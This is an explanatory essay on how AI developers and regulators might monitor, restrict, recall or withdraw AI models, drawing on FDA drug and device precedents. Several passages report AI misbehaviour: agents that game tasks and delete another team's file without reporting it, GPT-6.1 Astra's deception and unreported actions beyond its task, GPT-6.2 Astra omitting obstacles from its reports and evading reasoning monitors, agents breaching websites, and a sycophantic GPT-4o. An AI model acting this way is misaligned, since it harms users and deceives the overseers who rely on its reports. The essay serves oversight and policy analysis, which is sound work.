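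Harm that builds up over months is the hardest to judge. If a user becomes dependent on a chatbot or develops delusions, an evaluator can replay the conversations and check whether each answer was acceptable, but can't find out whether the same person would have been harmed with a different chatbot. If the person gets better after giving up the chatbot, that is also weak evidence that it caused the harm, because they may also have started treatment or moved back in with family.

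Coincidences are also common when a product has many users. Suppose one person in 100,000 has a first psychotic episode each week. Among a chatbot's 100 million weekly users, about 1,000 would have a first episode every week even if the chatbot harmed nobody. Their families might reasonably suspect the chatbot, and some of them could be right. To find out, researchers would have to compare groups of users over time, such as users the developer had randomly assigned to different versions.

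### What reports about AI medical devices left out

The FDA already collects reports of harm from medical devices, including those that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the FDA's database of these reports works for AI devices. The agency had authorised 950 such devices by August 2024. The paper covered 823, which had 943 reports between 2010 and 2023.

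Much of the basic information was missing.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be slightly too high, since the paper's counts for that row come to 65%. Location is missing for nearly all medical devices, so that gap has little to do with AI. The missing dates are more damaging, because without them an assessor can't check the timing of an event or tell which version of the software was running.

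Some of the completed entries were misleading. The database contained two deaths, both of people who used a blood glucose monitor, but nothing in either report suggested that the device was responsible. One injury followed a heart scan that wrongly came back clear, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. The number of reports was also a poor guide to which product was more worrying. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, many of which described mistakes by users, such as testing with an expired strip. A heart monitoring system had only two, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts. Babic and colleagues also had no figures on how much each device was used, and they suggest that some makers may have more reports because they are more diligent about filing them.

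Some faults can't be detected from a report about one patient. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it estimates an 80% chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but only someone who sees all 100 results can tell. Individual reports also wouldn't reveal that a chatbot is slightly too confident about medical questions.

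Babic and colleagues recommend that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. They also recommend that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results and whether accuracy differs between groups. The researchers want better checks on the quality of reports, and labels that state which kinds of patient a device was tested on. These measures would suit general-purpose models, with shorter intervals after a rushed launch.

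Another proposal is to have independent investigators examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would make the database more accurate, but it would cause the delay that drug companies avoid by reporting suspected harms before confirming them.

Better reports would still not catch every fault. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reports of harm after sale, while 5.8% had been recalled. Some of the recalled devices must therefore have had no such report.

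### Comparing versions in the laboratory

A fixed test avoids several of these problems, because every model gets the same tasks and publicity doesn't affect the count. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private.

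One scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) closely resembles the invented case of the deleted files. An agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
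| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The most useful comparisons are between related models. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. An investigator needs to know the exact version, so an incident report that names only "Claude" or "Gemini" is incomplete. CyberScoop reports that the UK AI Security Institute found no link in its tests between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that researchers think the cause lies in how developers train models. A newer model could therefore cheat more or less than the one it replaces, which is another reason to measure each version.

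Small differences between models may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, though its improvement on Opus 5 is probably real. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It can also be hard to tell what went wrong from an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that a developer might fix quickly. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, which should help tell the two apart.

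The tracker can't show how often a model cheats in real use, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to measure cheating and they aren't a random sample of what customers ask for. A score of 0.8% does not mean that a model cheats on eight of every 1,000 real tasks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell from the alignment tests that companies report whether training made the models safer or merely taught them to game the tests. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of gaming, but a developer can still train a model on similar ones.

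Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, since it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Laboratory results are most useful alongside user reports, because the two can mislead for different reasons. News coverage can prompt more people to report a problem, but it doesn't affect scores on a private test. An unrealistic test may show failures that customers don't experience. If reports of deleted files rise after an update and the new version also deletes more files than the old one on the same test, the update is the likely cause. The developer then has good reason to check whether the evidence meets the conditions it set in advance for restricting the model.

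## Setting the conditions for restricting or withdrawing a model

A withdrawal trigger is a condition, written in advance, that requires the developer to restrict or remove a model once the evidence meets it. Without one, the developer has to decide how much harm is too much when customers already depend on the model and every finding is open to dispute. Drug companies and regulators have often faced this decision, and two well-known cases each lasted more than four years.

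### Vioxx and Makena

Merck designed the painkiller Vioxx to be easier on the stomach than older drugs.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx. |
| March 2000 | Merck learns the results of VIGOR, a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients. Heart attacks were several times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older painkiller. |
| November 2000 | The trial is published with 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. Three more on Vioxx are missing. |
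| September 2001 | The FDA warns Merck for playing down the heart findings in its promotion. |
| April 2002 | The FDA adds the findings to the label. |
| September 2004 | A second trial finds that 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 26 on placebo. Merck withdraws the drug. |

Merck argued in 2000 that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does, which would make Vioxx look bad by comparison. The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether this was true. The explanation was reasonable, but nobody had set a date for testing it or a result that would end sales. The answer came from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, when the drug was already earning Merck about $2.5 billion a year.

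In a 2004 Lancet paper, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials and calculated that by the end of 2000 the data already showed about 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Some of those cases occurred before anyone had seen the VIGOR results, so an early withdrawal would not have prevented all of them.

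Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, had accelerated approval, so its maker did owe a trial by which to judge it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval because fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. |
| March 2019 | The confirmatory trial, with 1,708 women, fails. Births before 35 weeks were 11.0% on Makena and 11.5% on placebo. |
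| October 2019 | FDA advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal. |
| October 2020 | The FDA proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing. |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place. Advisers vote 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on sale. |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws the approval. |

The company argued that the trial had enrolled the wrong women. Most lived in Russia or Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women in the first trial. The criticism may be fair, but the company ran the trial itself and could have raised the problem years earlier. If the two sides had agreed at the start which patients would make the trial a fair test, they would have had much less to argue about in 2019.

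### Delays in 462 withdrawals

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reports a search for every medicine that a company or regulator had withdrawn over side effects since 1950. The median time from the first published report of the side effect to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, but a quarter took eight years or more.

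Over the decades, reports of drug side effects have appeared sooner after launch. But Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the time between report and withdrawal, and drugs whose side effects were reported early were not withdrawn any faster afterwards. Better monitoring therefore seems to have revealed side effects earlier without speeding up the decision to withdraw. A developer that spends heavily on monitoring but sets no conditions for withdrawing a model could likewise detect harms earlier without acting on them any faster.

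Countries also reached different decisions about the same drug. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Case reports were the best evidence available in 71% of cases, though the figure was 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008.

Some of these delays are reasonable, since one report of a side effect is seldom enough to justify a withdrawal. The review also leaves out drugs that were suspected of harm but turned out to be safe. Even so, six years seems longer than regulators should need to decide. Onakpoya and colleagues call for universal guidelines on when to withdraw a drug, and for temporary suspensions or restrictions while the studies are done.

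### The legal grounds for withdrawing an accelerated approval

American law gives the FDA four grounds for withdrawing an accelerated approval:

- The company does not carry out the required trial with due diligence.
- The trial fails to confirm the benefit.
- Other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective.
- The company promotes the drug with false or misleading material.

Most of the early withdrawals of accelerated approvals followed failed trials, and some followed trials that the company never finished, according to Pink Sheet's *The ABCs Of Accelerated Approval Withdrawals*.

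Makena met the second ground in March 2019. It stayed on sale because the company had a right to a public hearing and could go on selling the drug until the hearing was over. The 2022 reform replaced that hearing with shorter steps. The FDA gives notice and its reasons, and takes public comments. The company can meet the commissioner or a deputy and appeal in writing. It can also ask for a meeting of outside advisers if none have considered the matter yet.

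The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a cancer drug. It took about seven months from notice to final decision (July 2023 to February 2024), compared with 30 months for Makena. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer centre, still called the withdrawal "arduous" and said it kept reviewers from working on other drugs, according to a summary in Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

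Seven months may be longer than an AI model's life as a product. A developer should be able to contest a finding, but the restriction should stay in force while the developer contests it.

### Writing a trigger and choosing the response

To write a usable trigger, the developer has to decide what will be counted, what count requires action, who confirms it, what happens next and by when, and what would lift the restriction. "We will act if we see serious problems" leaves all of these undecided. For the agent launched on 1 March 2027 in the earlier example, a trigger might read: "If the outside evaluator confirms one case in which the agent switched off its monitoring without being asked, the developer will remove its access to system settings within 24 hours. The developer will restore access after 3,000 new, varied runs without a failure."

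A developer that writes its own triggers has an incentive to write ones that never fire. The outside evaluator should therefore agree to them, and the developer should publish them with the system card. The developer may have good reasons to change a trigger later, but it should do so before the relevant data arrive. Missing data should also be a trigger, so that if the developer stops publishing its failure counts, the restriction applies as though the count had exceeded the limit.

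Some faults don't require removing the model. Instead of withdrawing a drug, the FDA can add a warning to its label, tell doctors not to give it to certain patients, or write to doctors directly. A developer has a similar range of responses.

| Response | Evidence that calls for it |
|---|---|
| Warn users and deployers | A safety signal that nobody has yet reproduced |
| Limit features or users | A reproduced fault confined to one tool, task or group of users, or an overdue post-release test |
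| Roll back to the earlier version | The new version fails clearly more often than the old one under the same conditions |
| Suspend the model | The failure rate crosses the agreed line and no narrower limit would contain it, or one confirmed event is grave enough |
| Withdraw the model | The fault survives the attempted fix, or no available safeguard can contain a dangerous ability |

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model flattering. This worked because the previous version was better. When the previous version has the same fault, the developer has to limit the affected feature or suspend both versions.

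Each response also needs a time limit, or the mildest one becomes permanent. Vioxx carried its label warning for 29 months while the main question remained unresolved. A developer could promise that if nobody has explained a signal within 14 days, it will restrict the affected feature until somebody does.

### A worked trigger for a failure rate

The figures in this example are invented. A developer and its evaluator tolerate 1 serious failure per 100,000 sessions and regard 3 per 100,000 as unacceptable. They accept a 5% chance of restricting a model that fails at the tolerated rate and a 10% chance of clearing one that fails at the unacceptable rate.

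They will want to look at the count every day. That rules out an ordinary 5% significance test, because anyone who repeats one daily will eventually flag almost any model. Abraham Wald, a statistician, devised a sequential test during the Second World War that lets inspectors check as often as they like and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It scores how much better the unacceptable rate explains the data than the tolerated rate does. For k failures in n sessions, the score is very nearly

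L = k × ln(0.00003/0.00001) − n × (0.00003 − 0.00001)

Each failure adds ln 3, about 1.10, and every 100,000 sessions take away 2. The two error rates fix the lines:

Restrict the model if L ≥ ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89

Clear the model if L ≤ ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25

At 200,000 sessions, six failures give a score of 6.59 − 4 = 2.59, just below the upper line. A seventh failure raises the score to 3.69, which is above the line.

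| Sessions so far | Restrict at | Clear at |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4 failures | not yet possible |
| 100,000 | 5 | not yet possible |
| 200,000 | 7 | 1 or none |
| 300,000 | 9 | 3 or fewer |
| 500,000 | 12 | 7 or fewer |

The evaluator keeps counting while the result stays between the two lines. If the true rate equals either of the two rates, the evaluator needs about 200,000 sessions on average to reach a decision. A popular model handles that many in under an hour, so reviewing the sessions takes longer than collecting them.

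The test counts only reviewed sessions, and only the failures the reviewer catches in them. If the reviewer misses half the failures, a model with the unacceptable rate of 3 will appear to have a rate of 1.5 and will pass the test about three times out of four. The evaluator should measure the miss rate first and adjust both rates for it.

A cleared model also needs a new round of testing, because its failure rate can rise later. Each round carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, so after 14 rounds a sound model is more likely than not to have been restricted at least once. For continuous monitoring, the two sides could lower that risk to 0.1% a round. The threshold for restriction at 200,000 sessions would then rise from seven failures to ten.

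### Harms too rare or too grave to count

Suppose a model gives decisive help with a biological weapon in one session out of a billion. At 10 million sessions a day, this would happen about once every 100 days. No evaluator could measure such a low rate in time, and the first failure might cause the catastrophe that the trigger was meant to prevent.

For harms like this, the trigger can be a capability that tests show the model has. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted before it had proof, which is sensible when a wrong guess could do so much harm.

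A capability trigger can require better safeguards instead of removal, as GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating did. After launch, the risk depended on whether those safeguards worked, so the matching trigger would be a single event, such as a confirmed case of someone bypassing every safeguard and getting serious help with an attack.

Drug makers have acted on very few cases when the harm was grave and rarely occurred without the drug. Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, received accelerated approval in November 2004. Three months later, its makers suspended sales after two patients in trials developed a brain infection so rare that coincidence was implausible. Two cases of a common symptom such as headache would not have shown that the drug was responsible. Tysabri returned in 2006 with a compulsory patient registry.

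There is a partial precedent in AI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. That was easier than withdrawing a product, since no customer was using the model.

### Would GPT-6.1 Astra have been withdrawn after launch?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not tell people about some of the things it had or hadn't done (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

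*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up a good deal by cancelling it. Jain said the company had to find the right balance between a model that stays within its task and one that gives up too easily, but outsiders can't check whether a model meets that standard.

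If the same findings had emerged in November, after a launch, OpenAI's published policies would probably not have required it to withdraw the model. Its Preparedness Framework bases precautions on dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra that month, the categories were biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework has no separate threshold for deception. The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control, but it doesn't appear to set a level of deception at which OpenAI must withdraw a released model.

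OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later suggests that the bar is flexible. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's own findings. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Leaving out obstacles resembles a fault that helped to sink GPT-6.1. The problem may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without a published number.

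Anthropic once came closer to a true withdrawal trigger. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if the model crossed a capability threshold and the company could not contain the risk by other means. The thresholds concerned weapons and automated AI research, so deception alone would not have met them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

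Given the responses set out above, the findings on GPT-6.1 would have supported a rollback, because its predecessor was less deceptive and still available. OpenAI might also have had the data to notice the problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors every session in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers. But a trigger based only on this monitoring would be weak, because Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

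Under SB 53, California could fine a large developer for ignoring triggers that it included in its safety framework. The developer therefore has a legal reason to leave them out, and customers and evaluators have a reason to insist on including them.

### Who can force a developer to act

The European Union has the clearest power to intervene. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also demand safety measures if an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a risk across the EU, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The law sets no failure rate or event that obliges the Commission to act.

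American regulators have to use laws written for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has forced companies to stop using AI systems before. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Both cases ended in settlements, long after the conduct began. The agency would have to show that a developer misled or unfairly harmed consumers, which is different from showing that a model is dangerous.

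CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state's attorney general subpoenaed the company after a series of incidents. The state sued OpenAI in November. According to Kobie, the incidents OpenAI had admitted by late September included its agents breaching an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and leaking 53 images from ChatGPT users. A court can order a company to stop an unlawful practice, but SB 53 itself provides for fines, not for removing a model.

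The federal government has moved fastest with export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls directly on a model's weights.

Congress is considering more direct powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

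| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards. |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model. |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders to halt. |

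Approval before release would do little about a fault that appears in the second month of use. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act look better suited to such faults, and they would be available almost immediately, though most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills and the delay its biggest problem. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline with two Democrats on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

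The narrower AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A draft Senate bill from September would also let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

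A weak federal power could be worse than none. Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Such a test would also rule out the early, mild restrictions that work best on a fault nobody fully understands yet. Anthropic has said it will rewrite a different part of the draft, the wording on state laws.

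### False alarms, lost benefits and political misuse

Fixed conditions will sometimes trigger restrictions on a sound model, and a rival or prankster might file false reports to cause this. Counting only failures that an evaluator has confirmed excludes most false reports. The two sides can choose the rate of statistical false alarms, as in the worked example, and should accept a higher rate where the response is easy to undo. Weak evidence can justify limiting one tool for a week, since that does little harm, but a permanent withdrawal should require much stronger evidence.

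A more serious objection is that restricting or withdrawing a model deprives users of its benefits. Onakpoya and colleagues note that drug withdrawals can deprive patients of effective medicines and damage public confidence in other medicines. In February 2005, after reviewing the evidence on Vioxx's risks, an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 that the drug should be allowed back on the market, because some patients did well on it after doing badly on all the alternatives. Merck never brought it back. Users of a withdrawn model may also have work that no other model does as well, and some will switch to a less safe one.

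If a model is withdrawn, most users can return to an older version, an option that patients taken off a drug often lack. A developer can also let a hospital or a security firm keep using a restricted model under supervision, much as the FDA allowed supervised use of the drug Tysabri. The model's benefits are also a reason to write the conditions before launch, when the developer can weigh benefits against harms and set the tolerated rate of harm accordingly, without a quarter's revenue depending on the decision.

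Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. A government that can remove a model can threaten to do so because it dislikes the company or what the model tells users about the government. Critics such as the Cato Institute point to the Fable episode. The weak safeguards were a real fault, but nobody had said beforehand how serious a fault would justify removal, so outsiders could not tell whether another company would have been treated the same way as Anthropic.

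Written conditions would help here if they applied to every developer and required the government to publish its finding, give reasons and allow a quick appeal, as the FDA now must. They would make it easier for a court to see that an administration had ignored them, though they would not stop one that was determined to do so.

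## Taking a model out of use, and how retirement differs from a recall

Once the evidence justifies removing a model, the developer still has to stop people using it. Developers often remove old models, but usually by retiring them. A developer retires a model because a newer one has replaced it, and customers can normally keep using the old one until an announced date. By contrast, a company recalls a drug because the drug is faulty, so the company has to find it, get people to stop using it and check that they have.

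### Recall, withdrawal, discontinuation and correction

US regulations in eCFR's *Title 21* define a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers illegal and would otherwise take legal action against. A drug recall often covers only certain batches, so patients have to compare the lot number on their packet with those in the notice.

When the FDA withdraws a drug's approval, as it did with Makena, the company loses permission to sell any of it, including properly made batches. A "market withdrawal" is much milder. A company removes or corrects a product over a minor violation, or over none at all. FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* gives the example of a product removed because of tampering, with no evidence of manufacturing or distribution problems.

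A company can also discontinue a drug because it sells badly or because the company has a better one. Patients may finish the packets they have. For certain vital medicines, American law requires the company to warn the FDA, normally six months before it stops production.

A correction leaves the product where it is. The company may repair it, change its label or monitor the patients who received it. A correction counts as a recall if the violation is serious enough, so a recall doesn't always involve returning the product.

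| Act | Who decides | Closest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a faulty batch | Usually the company | Rolling back a faulty version |
| Withdrawal of approval | The FDA | A government order to stop offering a model |
| Discontinuation | The company | Retirement |
| Correction | Usually the company | Changing the model's standing instructions or filters |

Withdrawal of approval has only a rough equivalent for AI models, because American developers don't need approval to release them. The nearest case so far is the US government's use of export controls against Claude Fable.

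The EU's AI Act instead distinguishes a recall from a withdrawal. Under Article 3, a recall is any measure meant to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. These definitions cover AI systems. The Act also gives the Commission power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn or recalled, but it doesn't define the two terms separately for models. This gap matters little when a model runs only on the developer's servers, since switching it off both withdraws and recalls it.

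### How the FDA grades and checks a recall

The FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes according to how dangerous the product is. The FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* also describes how far down the supply chain recalls in each class generally reach. The last column of this table adds invented examples of faults in AI models.

| Class | Likely harm | Usual reach of a drug recall | Comparable fault in a model |
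|---|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Patients | A hospital's agent changes drug doses on its own. |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Pharmacies and other retailers | An agent deletes files that customers can restore. |
| III | Harm is unlikely | Wholesalers | The system card gives the wrong score for one test. |

In the two milder recall classes, patients can usually keep taking the medicine they have. The FDA warns that stopping a medicine sometimes does more harm than continuing to take it after a recall.

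The company also has to check that the people who received the product got the recall notice and acted on it. The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, sets five levels of checking. The company contacts everyone who received the product at Level A, more than 10% of them at Level B, 10% at Level C, 2% at Level D and no one at Level E.

Companies carry out most drug recalls voluntarily. FDA's *Product Recalls, Including Removals and Corrections* (2020) lists the products that the agency can order a company to recall, which include infant formula, medical devices, tobacco and biological products, but not ordinary medicines. Still, companies are not entirely free to refuse when the FDA asks for a recall, because they risk having a court seize the product. The agency also reviews the company's recall plan and steps in if the recall isn't working. No agency routinely reviews an American AI developer's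 plan for rolling back a model, or steps in if the rollback isn't working.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

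OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It tested each change in the update separately, and each looked like an improvement. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and people sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them.

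The company then added tests for flattery to its launch process. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and user ratings looked good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. It had not announced the April update in advance, but it planned to announce future updates, even small ones, along with their known limitations.

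This was much like the recall of a faulty batch, with the earlier version as the replacement. The Sunday night change was a correction. Under the FDA's definitions, however, the whole episode would have been only a market withdrawal, because no regulator considered the update illegal. An American definition of recall for AI would need to be based on harm, since few US rules apply to models.

The fault's class is harder to determine. Most people who received a few days of flattery suffered no lasting harm, which suggests Class II at most. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If the update seriously harmed one in a million of them, it harmed 500 people. The FDA's classes depend on the risk to each person exposed, which works well enough for a few thousand bottles, but a developer should also multiply that risk by the number of users.

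### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and the company brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

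The final retirement is happening in stages. The dates come from that announcement, from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and from OpenAI's schedule for programmers.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT. |
| 13 February 2026 | It removes the model from ChatGPT. |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lose it in their customised chatbots. |
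| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI tells programmers that access through the API will end. |
| 14 January 2027 | The two remaining API versions are due to shut down. |

OpenAI gave three reasons for the February removal: newer models had gained more of the personality that people liked in GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day, and the company wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. The 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then. If the percentage is of all users, it also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, since people on the free plan couldn't.

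None of those reasons is about safety. Several lawsuits, including the Raine family's, blame GPT-4o for serious harm, but OpenAI will have kept selling it to programmers for eleven months after removing it from ChatGPT, which would make no sense if it were recalling the model as dangerous. Both retirements were commercial decisions, and in August 2025 OpenAI reversed its decision.

The difference matters to anyone counting safety actions, because a developer could retire a faulty model without disclosing the fault. The FDA tells companies not to write "market withdrawal" in a recall notice, because the term doesn't convey what a recall is. A developer that removes a model because it is unsafe should likewise call the removal a "recall" and state the fault, even if it was about to retire the model anyway.

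### The steps of a model recall

Suppose the developer in the earlier example releases a new version of its agent on 15 March 2027. On 20 March the outside evaluator confirms that this version deletes customers' files, which the 1 March version does not do. The deletions are continuing, so the developer should first remove the agent's permission to delete anything, which might take minutes. American rules likewise allow a drug company to start a recall before the FDA has reviewed its plan.

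The developer must next find every affected copy. Many models have dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, that work like lot numbers. But a deployer may have asked for "the latest version" without recording which one it got, and the fault may depend on standing instructions that aren't part of the name. The developer therefore needs a log that ties each request to a version and its settings. It also has to track versions that customers have trained further. Under OpenAI's schedule, these are shut down together with the model they are based on, and a recall should do the same. Some customers may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, so a recall would have to reach those copies too.

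The developer then writes to the deployers. According to the eCFR, a drug recall notice identifies the product, tells customers to stop using and distributing it, explains what to do with it and, where appropriate, asks them to pass the notice on. The FDA advises companies to write only to customers who received the affected batches, because many customers already get hundreds of irrelevant notices a year and stop paying attention. An AI developer can follow this advice more exactly than most drug companies, since its logs record who used the faulty version between 15 and 20 March. It usually doesn't know who its deployers' customers are, so the deployers have to pass the notice on to them.

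With the warnings sent, the developer can move everyone back to the version of 1 March. This may disrupt a deployer that has spent the week adapting its product to the new version. For ordinary retirements, OpenAI recommends that customers run typical requests through both models and compare the results before they switch. It now promises at least six months' notice for most models, unless safety requires less. Programmers using GPT-4o got three months. In a recall, there may be no notice. The best protection is for the developer to keep the previous version running for some weeks after each release, and for deployers to test their products on it as a fallback. If the previous version has a serious fault of its own, the developer may have to offer a safer model that can do less.

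Restoring the old version doesn't bring back files that the faulty one has already deleted. The developer should search its logs for deletions by the faulty version, tell the owners and help them recover the files before their backups expire. Drug companies do something similar when they monitor patients who have taken a recalled product. Bad advice is much harder to correct. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback doesn't mention contacting users whom the flattering version had encouraged to act rashly, and finding them would be difficult without reading many private conversations.

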